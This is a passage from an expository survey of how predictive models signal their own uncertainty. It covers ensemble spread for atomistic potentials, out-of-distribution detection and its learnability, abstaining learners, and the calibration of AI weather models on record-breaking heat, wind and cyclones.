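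The spread of an ensemble's predictions can indicate its error well when its members are different enough. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven existing potentials with various architectures, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On more than a million arrangements of atoms, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.87. For one alloy of four metals, discarding the fewer than 5% of arrangements with the largest spread cut the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1 electronvolts per ångström.

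Variety among the ensemble's members only partly explains the contrast with the 0.229 that Mehdi and colleagues found. The errors in Liu's test ranged from tiny to very large, which makes them easier to rank, and a single potential's own confidence score also reached 0.87. But that score was worse at catching the largest errors. The ensemble kept the typical force error below 0.06 electronvolts per ångström at answer rates up to about 80%, compared with about 40% for the single potential.

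Carbon was again an exception, since errors were large even for the arrangements with the least disagreement. Liu and colleagues also measured every error against DFT, so their results can't show whether the spread would reveal a mistake in DFT itself, which all eleven potentials were trained to reproduce.

They then used the spread to decide which DFT calculations to run when training a fast potential for tungsten. They ran DFT only where the eleven potentials disagreed and used the best potential's predictions everywhere else. The new potential was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT, but needed only 4% of the DFT calculations. A spread that is too large leads to an unnecessary calculation, while one that is too small puts a wrong answer into the new potential's training data.

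## Can a predictor recognise a case unlike its training data?

Ensembles and posteriors measure how much candidate models disagree about the answer, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all the models make on an unfamiliar input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors examine the input itself. If a detector could identify inputs unlike the training data, a user could send those to the fallback even when the predictor was confident.

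### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector gives each input a score, and the user abstains when the score passes a threshold. Developers mostly use three kinds of score:

- Top class probability is the largest probability that a classifier gives to any label. A low value makes the input suspicious.
- Distance in feature space uses the network's second-to-last layer, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features. The developer measures how far a new input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class. In the usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, a gap counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.
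- Estimated density comes from a generative model, a network that learns how probable different inputs are. A low density makes the input suspicious.

Developers rarely have out-of-distribution (OOD) cases when they choose the detector's threshold, so they set it using familiar cases, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of them. They then test the detector on inputs from another dataset. One common measure is the share of OOD cases the detector wrongly accepts at that 95% threshold. Another is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random OOD case as more unusual than a random familiar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

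The AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD cases are, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but the number of wrong answers a user gets does. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and OOD cases. The centres of the curves are then 2.33 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar cases also accepts 24.8% of OOD cases. Suppose also that the predictor is wrong on 2% of the familiar cases it answers and 60% of the OOD ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

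| OOD share of all cases | Familiar cases accepted | OOD cases accepted | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,405 | 25 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 8,550 | 248 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,239 | 14.0% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 1,982 | 31.6% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The bottom row may well match the situation of a chemist looking for new kinds of drug, because the search is for unfamiliar molecules. A stricter threshold would accept only 80% of familiar cases and 7% of OOD cases, but about a quarter of the accepted cases in the bottom row would still be OOD.

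### Why foreign images looked more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density could fail completely at recognising cases unlike the training data. Density seems the most principled of the scores, and researchers had proposed it for this purpose since at least 1994. The team trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

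Likelihood here is measured in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, new photographs from that dataset averaged 3.464 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house number had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that rejected low densities would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 photographs first. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same pattern, and averaging five models made almost no difference. The problem did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

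A bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1 illustrates the explanation. Its log density at *x* is a constant minus *x*²/2. For a dataset with a mean of 0 and a variance of *v*, the average log density is the constant minus *v*/2, so a dataset with the same mean and a smaller variance gets a higher average. The house numbers had roughly the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but varied less in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this argument for a simplified model. It implies that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, which they confirmed by experiment. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

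An input can have a high density and still be atypical. For a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all random draws lie about 55 standard deviations away. If the training data followed this distribution, an input at the exact centre would look like none of them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect estimate of the familiar data's density is not enough to identify out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, because the user also has to know something about the OOD cases. In its example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The familiar density is the same at −2 as at 2, but the OOD density is about 7 times the familiar density at 2 and about 1/400 of it at −2.

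### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to scores taken from classifiers. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes, and these may not distinguish those classes from everything else. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. In feature space, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

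Top class probability measures doubt about which label is right, so it can be low for a familiar image with two correct labels, such as a photograph of a desk and a lamp. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs of this kind with photographs of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Scores based on the classifier's outputs also accepted many OOD images as familiar, more than 60% on average at the 95% threshold across 14 networks trained on a standard set of photographs.

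They then measured how much of the failure a better score could fix. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. This gave it information that no real detector has, but it still couldn't fully separate the two groups. Choosing the most useful features for each OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one dataset made detection worse on others.

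The obvious remedies had costs or gaps:

- More training data made a Bayesian detector worse. Its posterior narrowed as the data grew, so it had less epistemic uncertainty to report, although just as many unknown classes existed.
- An extra "something else" class worked only for things like the examples in it. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "something else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.
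- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

The argument is strongest for new classes, where every label the classifier can output is wrong. Much of science isn't like that. For example, a network that predicts unfolding temperatures could be right about a protein unlike any in its training data, and abstaining would then waste an experiment. Li and colleagues accept this for covariate shift, and say users often want a model that works on images from a new hospital rather than one that flags them.

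In Broster and colleagues' protein–ligand tests, too, unfamiliar cases were not always predicted less accurately than familiar ones. The model runs were right more often on unfamiliar cases where they agreed than on familiar cases where they disagreed, so a user who abstained on the unfamiliar group and accepted predictions for the familiar one would have kept the worse predictions. Only a new ligand pose, not a new chemical structure, was clearly associated with lower accuracy, so it also matters which kind of novelty a detector measures.

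Knowing that a molecule is unlike the training data can still add information. In Srivastava and Kassetty's lipophilicity test, a novelty score could have caught some errors that the interval widths missed. To find out whether a score does catch such errors, a chemist has to compare it with measured errors on the kind of molecule in question.

### When detection is impossible to learn

Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD cases from familiar data alone. They count a problem as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible level as its training data grow, whichever OOD cases from a stated range turn up. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the range includes every possible OOD case.

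One reason is that familiar and OOD compounds can share features. Suppose that 10% of familiar compounds and 50% of OOD compounds contain a certain ring of atoms, and a detector must either accept or reject all compounds with the ring. If 1% of all compounds are OOD, accepting those with the ring misclassifies 0.5% of all compounds, and rejecting them misclassifies 9.9%. If half are OOD, accepting them misclassifies 25% and rejecting them 5%. The better rule depends on how common OOD compounds are and how often they contain the ring, and no amount of familiar data shows either.

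Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can be impossible to learn even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could belong to either group. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that having no overlap isn't enough even for a weaker kind of learning, which sets no fixed limit on the number of examples needed.

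They also found conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. If every OOD input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an OOD input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth density. Real benchmarks may meet such conditions, which could be why detectors often do better on them than the pessimistic theorems suggest.

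A scientist can't confirm such a gap from familiar data. Some important differences are also small. For example, replacing a few residues in a binding pocket hardly changes a protein's sequence but can stop a drug from binding. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Concept shift can defeat even a perfect detector. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the patients seen by the model that predicts which infections an antibiotic will cure. Resistance then spreads, while the patients and their symptoms stay the same. The share of patients flagged is:

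sum over all inputs of (how often the input occurs) × (chance that the detector flags it)

Neither factor involves the outcomes, so the detector still flags 5% of patients, and the same kinds of patient, even if the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%. Comparing whole batches of old and new inputs doesn't help, because the batches follow the same distribution. No detector that uses only inputs can reveal this drop in accuracy, however its developers trained it, so someone has to check whether the patients recovered.

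Measuring something new can let a detector pick up the change from the inputs. If the laboratory also records whether each infection carries a resistance gene, the same spread of resistance becomes a covariate shift, because carriers become more common while the drug's effect on them stays the same. But somebody must first know or suspect that the gene matters.

### Answering only when every candidate agrees

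Another line of theory limits wrong answers directly, without asking whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, consider a learner that receives inputs one at a time in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. For each input, the learner must either answer to within a set tolerance or reply "I don't know", in which case it then observes the outcome. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited.

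In the simplest method, for outcomes without noise, the learner starts with a list of possible rules, crosses off any that contradict an outcome, and answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" leads to at least one rule being eliminated, so with *N* rules the learner can say it at most *N* − 1 times. In the paper's example, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times in predicting fights for all 1,024 possible groups.

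This works like an ensemble that contains every candidate, including the true one, so the members can't all be wrong. The learner can also answer for inputs it has never seen. Suppose the cost of a stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the training data show that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Then (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. The cost of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so the learner outputs "I don't know" for that input, a difference that a distance score would miss.

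The guarantee covers any change in the inputs, but it requires the true rule to be among those the learner considers and to stay the same. For example, if a learner considers only straight lines and the true rule is *y* = *x*², it settles on *y* = *x* after seeing the values at 0 and 1, and never abstains again. At *x* = 2 it predicts 2 instead of 4, and it doesn't detect the error because it observes outcomes only after abstaining.

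A learner may have to abstain a very large number of times before it can predict reliably. When outcomes are noisy, even estimating one biased coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 observed flips under the standard bound. Rules of the form "toxic if the compound has features A, C and F" can require many more abstentions. With 40 yes-or-no features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes before finding the rule, but one that must never be wrong could need on the order of a million abstentions.

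Allowing a few mistakes can sharply reduce the maximum number of abstentions, a trade-off that Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) analyse in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Suppose there are 10,000 possible rules for a yes-or-no question. With no mistakes allowed, the limit is 9,999 abstentions. If the learner may make one mistake and then sees the right answer, it can go with the majority of the rules whenever at most 100 disagree, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least 101 rules, and a mistake leaves at most 100, so the limit falls to about 200 abstentions. Their general method for finite lists of rules is too slow for large problems.

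### Rejecting cases from a batch

Scientists often have a batch of new inputs before they need any answers. The learner in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses labelled training data and the unlabelled batch to select which of the new inputs to reject. These inputs can come from any source, including an opponent.

The method first trains a classifier. It then searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. This works because the search includes the true rule among its candidates, so if the first classifier were wrong about many of the accepted inputs, the search would find a classifier that disagreed with it there.

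The batch matters because a classifier's mistakes can cluster. A network trained on lung scans from before 2019 might misread scans showing Covid-19. Each scan could look ordinary alone, even if a large group of them would look suspicious. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of upper and lower case. Their method rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it kept.

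The theorem limits both the share of new cases that the learner answers wrongly and the share of familiar cases that it rejects. These limits are loose unless there are very many examples. For a straight boundary in nine dimensions, with 100,000 training cases and 100,000 new inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner answers at most about 20% of new cases wrongly and rejects at most about 10% of familiar ones. Lowering the first limit to 1% would take about 60 million training cases and as many new inputs. These are worst-case limits, and the method may do much better in practice.

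No such limit exists for rejections among the *new* cases. The learner can reject a larger share of these than of familiar cases, by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. If the old and new inputs don't overlap at all, it may reject every new case. The rejections can also fall mainly on one group of people, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where that would be unfair. For a network trained mostly on light-skinned faces, they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

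The main result also assumes that some rule of the chosen type is exactly right for both old and new cases, so it does not cover concept shift. If the best available rule is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below 10% (the square root of 1%), up to a constant factor.

### Asking for help

Abstaining is most useful when the fallback also teaches the predictor something. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor, such as a doctor, how to handle a case. Some mistakes are irreparable, so the goal is to keep the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's.

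Their first theorem shows that if the right action can vary freely enough from one small region of inputs to the next, a learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases must guess in most regions. In the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The problem is solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar cases. The second condition means that following the mentor's advice from a similar case adds a risk no greater than a constant times the distance between the two cases. The learner mostly follows the policy that best fits the mentor's past advice. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and whenever no similar case supports the action it is about to take. Over a long enough run, both its extra risk compared with the mentor's and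 the share of cases on which it asks fall towards zero.

The number of cases needed depends on the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe each input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper limit on questions over a million cases is 100,000 with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. The corresponding upper limits on the extra chance of catastrophe are about 1% and 52%. A real learner may need less help, but most scientific inputs have far more than ten dimensions.

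The learner needs a distance that tracks consequences, which a standard out-of-distribution score may not provide, but it doesn't need to know the constant that links distance to risk. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. If doctors stop prescribing an antibiotic as resistance spreads, the advice they gave a year ago about a similar patient is out of date, but the learner will still treat it as a reason not to ask.

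## Does good average calibration cover rare and costly weather?

Plaut and colleagues' learner has to ask a mentor for the right answer, but weather forecasters can check every forecast by waiting a few days. They can also fall back on physics models, which weather centres run alongside the AI ones. If a record of calibration can justify trust in an opaque predictor, weather should be one of the easiest cases. But extreme weather, which does much of the harm, is too rare to affect the record much.

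### How AI models produce a range of forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in today's measurements can become a large error in next week's forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs its physics model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of the 50 runs predict a temperature above 35 °C in a town, the forecast chance is 30%.

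AI models produce their runs in other ways. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

- GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts with random noise and refines it into a map of the weather 12 hours ahead, given the two previous maps. It then uses the new map to predict the next one, up to 15 days ahead. Different noise gives a different run.
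- AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's own AI model, adds random numbers inside the network.
- FGN, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2, combines four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. Each network also receives 32 new random numbers at every step, to represent aleatoric uncertainty.
- NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a network for the rest.

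In an ensemble of interatomic potentials, the spread is a by-product of training several networks separately. The developers of these weather models instead train the spread to match past outcomes, so there is more reason to expect it to be calibrated, at least for weather that resembles past weather.

### What the ranked probability score rewards

The usual measure of such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible temperature, the forecast gives a probability that the true value will be no higher, and the outcome counts as 1 if that proves correct and 0 if not. The CRPS squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, as the Brier score does, and adds up the squares over all possible temperatures. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast with no spread, the score is the size of the error in degrees.

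Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how they trained FGN on this score using two runs at a time. With two runs, their version of the score is:

average distance of the runs from the outcome − half the distance between the runs

Suppose the runs predict 30 °C and 34 °C. If the outcome is 32 °C, the score is 2 − 2 = 0. If the outcome is 37 °C, the score is 5 − 2 = 3. In general, the score is zero when the outcome falls between the runs and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer run. Because the network generates the runs independently, it can't get a low score by always making one far too low and the other far too high. If it spreads the runs too widely, both will often land far from the outcome on the same side, and if it spreads them too little, the outcome will usually fall outside them. The average score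 is lowest when the runs have the same distribution as the real outcomes.

No real network reaches that minimum, and the score combines calibration with precision. A model can therefore score better than other models because its forecasts are more precise, even if its intervals are too narrow.

### Intervals that were too narrow

In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested five-day forecasts of temperature and rainfall from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM for 2022 to 2024. They used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs as a 90% interval. In most cases, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Coverage also varied by region, with GenCast's temperature intervals doing better over the ocean than over land and NeuralGCM's doing better over land.

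Some of the shortfall may come from having too few runs. If an ensemble of 25 runs is perfect, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions below, between or above them. With the most common way of interpolating between runs, the 5th percentile lies just above the second-lowest run, so about 8.5% of outcomes fall below it, and as many fall above the 95th percentile. A perfect ensemble of 25, the size used for AIFS-ENS, would therefore cover only about 83% of outcomes, and one of 56, the size used for GenCast, about 87%. More runs would reduce this shortfall, but as Asch and colleagues point out, no number of runs can correct errors in the network.

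Coverage was even lower when the true value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date, for every model and for both temperature and rainfall. But even an ideal forecast would have lower coverage on such days. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve, and the ideal forecast's errors are half as spread out as the temperatures. Its 90% intervals contain the true value on 90% of all days, but on only about 75% of the days that turn out to be among the hottest 5%. This is because selecting days that turned out hot also selects days that were hotter than anyone could have forecast. The lower coverage on extremes is therefore weaker evidence against the models than the shortfall across all days.

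### Widening the intervals after a miss

Asch and colleagues corrected the intervals with online conformal prediction, which pads both ends of each interval and adjusts the padding as outcomes arrive. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.5 °C, a miss (an outcome outside the interval) adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 °C to the padding and a hit removes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 °C, so one miss cancels out nine hits.

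The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes. If *M* of *T* forecasts miss, the padding changes in total by:

0.45*M* − 0.05(*T* − *M*) = 0.5(*M* − 0.1*T*)

Dividing by 0.5*T* gives:

miss rate − 10% = total change in padding / 0.5*T*

The padding can't grow or shrink without limit. Once it exceeds the range of possible temperatures, every interval contains the outcome, so the padding shrinks. If it becomes so negative that the intervals are empty, every forecast misses, so the padding grows. The top of the fraction therefore stays bounded while the bottom keeps growing, and the miss rate approaches 10%.

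This argument doesn't require new cases to be like old ones, so it holds under any distribution shift. But it guarantees only average coverage over time. A forecaster could achieve that by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days and an empty one on the tenth. Asch and colleagues' intervals were much more useful than that, since the correction left the CRPS almost unchanged.

The guarantee can also take a long time to become informative. For five-day forecasts at a place where temperatures span 60 °C, the proof shows that after *T* daily forecasts the miss rate is within 125/*T* of 10%. Getting within one percentage point could therefore take 12,500 forecasts, or 34 years. In practice, Asch and colleagues came that close within days, using a version that adjusts percentiles instead of degrees. However, a conformal method that updated as outcomes arrived did not improve Lee's business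 predictions.

The correction depends on outcomes, because only a hit or a miss changes the padding. If nobody ever solves a protein's structure, a prediction of that structure can't be used to adjust the padding. Even in weather, the outcome of a five-day forecast is known only five days after the forecast is issued. Suppose a heatwave begins after 20 hits in a row have moved each end of the interval inward by 1 °C. The first miss can affect only forecasts issued from that day on, and the earliest of those is for five days later. If the heatwave lasts five days, it will be over by then.

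The guarantee also doesn't extend to extremes. It limits the number of misses but not when they occur, so most of them could fall on extreme days. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input, and forecasters can't calibrate extreme days separately because they can identify them only afterwards. In Asch and colleagues' tests, the correction brought overall coverage almost exactly to its target. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved but stayed below 90%, and coverage of extreme rainfall barely improved.

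### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The 95th percentile is a mild standard for an extreme, since about one day in 20 exceeds it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined records instead, meaning readings from 2020 that were hotter, colder or windier than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. On land outside Antarctica, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring places.

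They tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. All four are deterministic, so they give one forecast instead of a range. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. On the records, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

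An average can easily hide this, because only about one land reading in 1,100 was a heat record. Suppose a new model reduces errors by 10% in ordinary weather but triples them on heat records. If the old model's errors were the same size in both cases, the average error still falls by 9.8%.

The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They think HRES did better because its equations still apply in conditions nobody has seen.

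They also report that record forecasts were correlated across the AI models, and infer that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence of shared errors, because three accurate models would also agree about when records occur. Stronger evidence is that all three underestimated the records. A forecaster who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have expected less extreme weather than occurred.

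### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only on the days when disaster struck, a forecaster's best strategy is to forecast a disaster every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes also penalizes good forecasts of the average. An ideal forecast of the average is too high about as much as it is too low, and selecting only the extreme outcomes discards the cases where it was too high.

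Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best forecast of the average is 38 °C. The table shows how this forecast would score on only the days that broke the record.

| Days included | Average outcome | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| all | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| record broken | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C too low |
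| broken by more than 2 °C | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C too low |
| broken by more than 4 °C | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C too low |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap. So the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that AI models can't extrapolate. This effect is especially relevant to these models because their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as the real weather.

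Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma. They reported errors for all weather and for records, and they ran a test that counted both false alarms and missed records. HRES still did better. It also did better than a version of GraphCast on cases where both models had *forecast* a record, which a user could have identified in advance.

The result also depends on which dataset counts as the true weather, so these checks don't settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against the same data, on a coarser grid. Against ERA5, GraphCast's typical error for heat records two days ahead was 1.4 °C and HRES's was 2.3 °C. Against the operational analysis, GraphCast's was 1.8 °C and HRES's was 1.2 °C. For wind records,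 HRES had smaller errors against both datasets.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the single forecasts contained. If a model always forecasts 38 °C before a 41 °C day, a user who knows this can still issue a warning. They converted each model's forecasts into the best-fitting probabilities, then scored these with a version of the CRPS that counts only the extreme part of the range but includes every day. GraphCast beat HRES on records for every variable and lead time. But they fitted the probabilities to the same data they tested on, so these scores are the best that recalibration could achieve. When they fitted the probabilities to earlier years for two of the models, the scores generally fell further short of this best case for more extreme weather.

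### Probabilistic models and record heat

Zhang and colleagues didn't test probabilistic AI models, but expected them to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same past weather. According to Physics World, the team is now testing them. Other researchers published tests in October 2026, and their results for heat mostly contradict that expectation.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. It uses the operational analysis as the truth and counts every case, record-breaking or not.

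| | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 | Physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | 21% | 24% | (baseline) |
| Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead | about 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| Records hotter than every run | 11–21% | 9–17% | 39–45% |

The second row tests calibration on record-breaking weather, and both AI models nearly pass. The physics ensemble's probabilities were too low, which could lead to bad decisions. Suppose opening emergency cooling centres costs 1 unit and being unprepared for record heat costs 20. By Chow's reasoning, a city should open the centres when the chance of a record is above 5%. If the true chance is always 1.48 times the stated one, a forecast of 4% means a true chance of 5.9%, and the city would wrongly leave the centres closed.

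Weather services usually correct such errors before issuing a forecast. Wessel and colleagues tried a standard correction, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread using past forecasts and outcomes. The corrected forecasts were well calibrated overall but overestimated the chance of records, which occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast. A user who checked only the overall calibration would have missed this.

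The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record readings for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The AI models lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, and the physics ensemble predicted records better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the physics ensemble, but about half of the station records were hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every physics run. Some of these misses occur because a forecast for a whole grid square can't match the temperature at every point in it. Even so, a town that relied on the raw forecasts would often have seen no run as hot as the record that followed.

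Van Velthoven and colleagues also used 2022 weather to test how well four AI ensembles forecast temperatures beyond the old records. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat records, and their advantage generally grew with the margin above the old record. But most of the improvement came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. For WeatherNext 2, this accounted for about 99% of the improvement in two-day forecasts of whether the old record would be exceeded. On the records that did occur, its score over the full range of temperatures was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's.

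Avoiding false alarms is valuable because people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong, but it doesn't show that a model predicts the disasters themselves well. The largest margin in the main comparison was two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Only 28 heat readings were available to test at that margin, and some may have come from the same heatwave. The AI ensembles gave such records 0.64 to 2.5 times as much probability as their frequency justified, and the physics ensemble gave them 8.3 times as much. Part of the physics ensemble's excess may come from using ERA5 to define the records, because the physics model's own climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

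### Is there a ceiling on what AI models predict?

An AI weather model would have a serious defect if it could never give any chance of heat more extreme than its training record. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) is evidence against such a limit. The researchers used an AI model to generate 7,424 versions of summer 2023, and some had heat extremes beyond both those observed and those in a physics ensemble.

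A larger ensemble tends to contain larger extremes. If a heatwave has a 1% chance of occurring, 50 independent runs have a 61% chance of containing no examples, while 7,424 runs should contain about 74. But across 30% of the globe, the AI heatwaves were also more intense than those the researchers extrapolated statistically from physics ensembles. The AI model may have simulated possible heatwaves that the smaller ensembles missed, or it may have exaggerated their intensity, and one real summer isn't enough to tell which.

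The 2024 rainfall in Dubai is a counterexample, because GraphCast predicted it well even though it was unprecedented there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI models may be able to predict new events that resemble past extremes in other regions. One event doesn't show how often such transfers succeed, but it does show that a local record need not be out of distribution for a network trained on global data. For example, the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such temperatures were already common elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that, conversely, an unfamiliar weather pattern need not break any record.

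### Storms and rain

Results for heat don't carry over to other kinds of extreme weather. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble at forecasting winds above the old records, but two of those three lost their advantage at longer lead times for winds that exceeded the records by larger margins. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 gave the most extreme winds 5.3 times the probability that their frequency justified.

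Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI models on tropical cyclones. For the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data, FGN predicted the location better than the physics ensemble about 90% of the time. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, especially in the first days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble came closer. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors. The test used only storms that occurred, so it couldn't measure how often each model predicted a cyclone that never formed.

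The training data may partly explain the weak winds. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the developers' further training on ECMWF's operational analysis did not remove the problem. Any network trained on ERA5 could reproduce this error, and a calibration test that uses ERA5 as the truth would not reveal it, just as tests against DFT would not reveal an error in DFT.

The evidence is thinner for heavy rain. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) studied the August 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. AIFS-ENS distinguished extreme days from others better than the physics ensemble did, up to five days ahead for rain in Pakistan and six for heat in China. But their measure would stay the same if every probability were halved, so it doesn't test calibration. Globally,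 all the models they tested became worse at picking out extremes as the extremes became rarer.

KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that Zhang's team recommends running AI and physics models in parallel and not relying on AI alone when the stakes are high. The later tests support running both, but they don't support treating the physics model as safer for every extreme. In a heatwave, the raw physics ensemble could give probabilities that are too low. For a cyclone, a forecaster might use FGN for the likely path and check its peak winds against the physics ensemble.

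## Do legible theories predict better where data run out?

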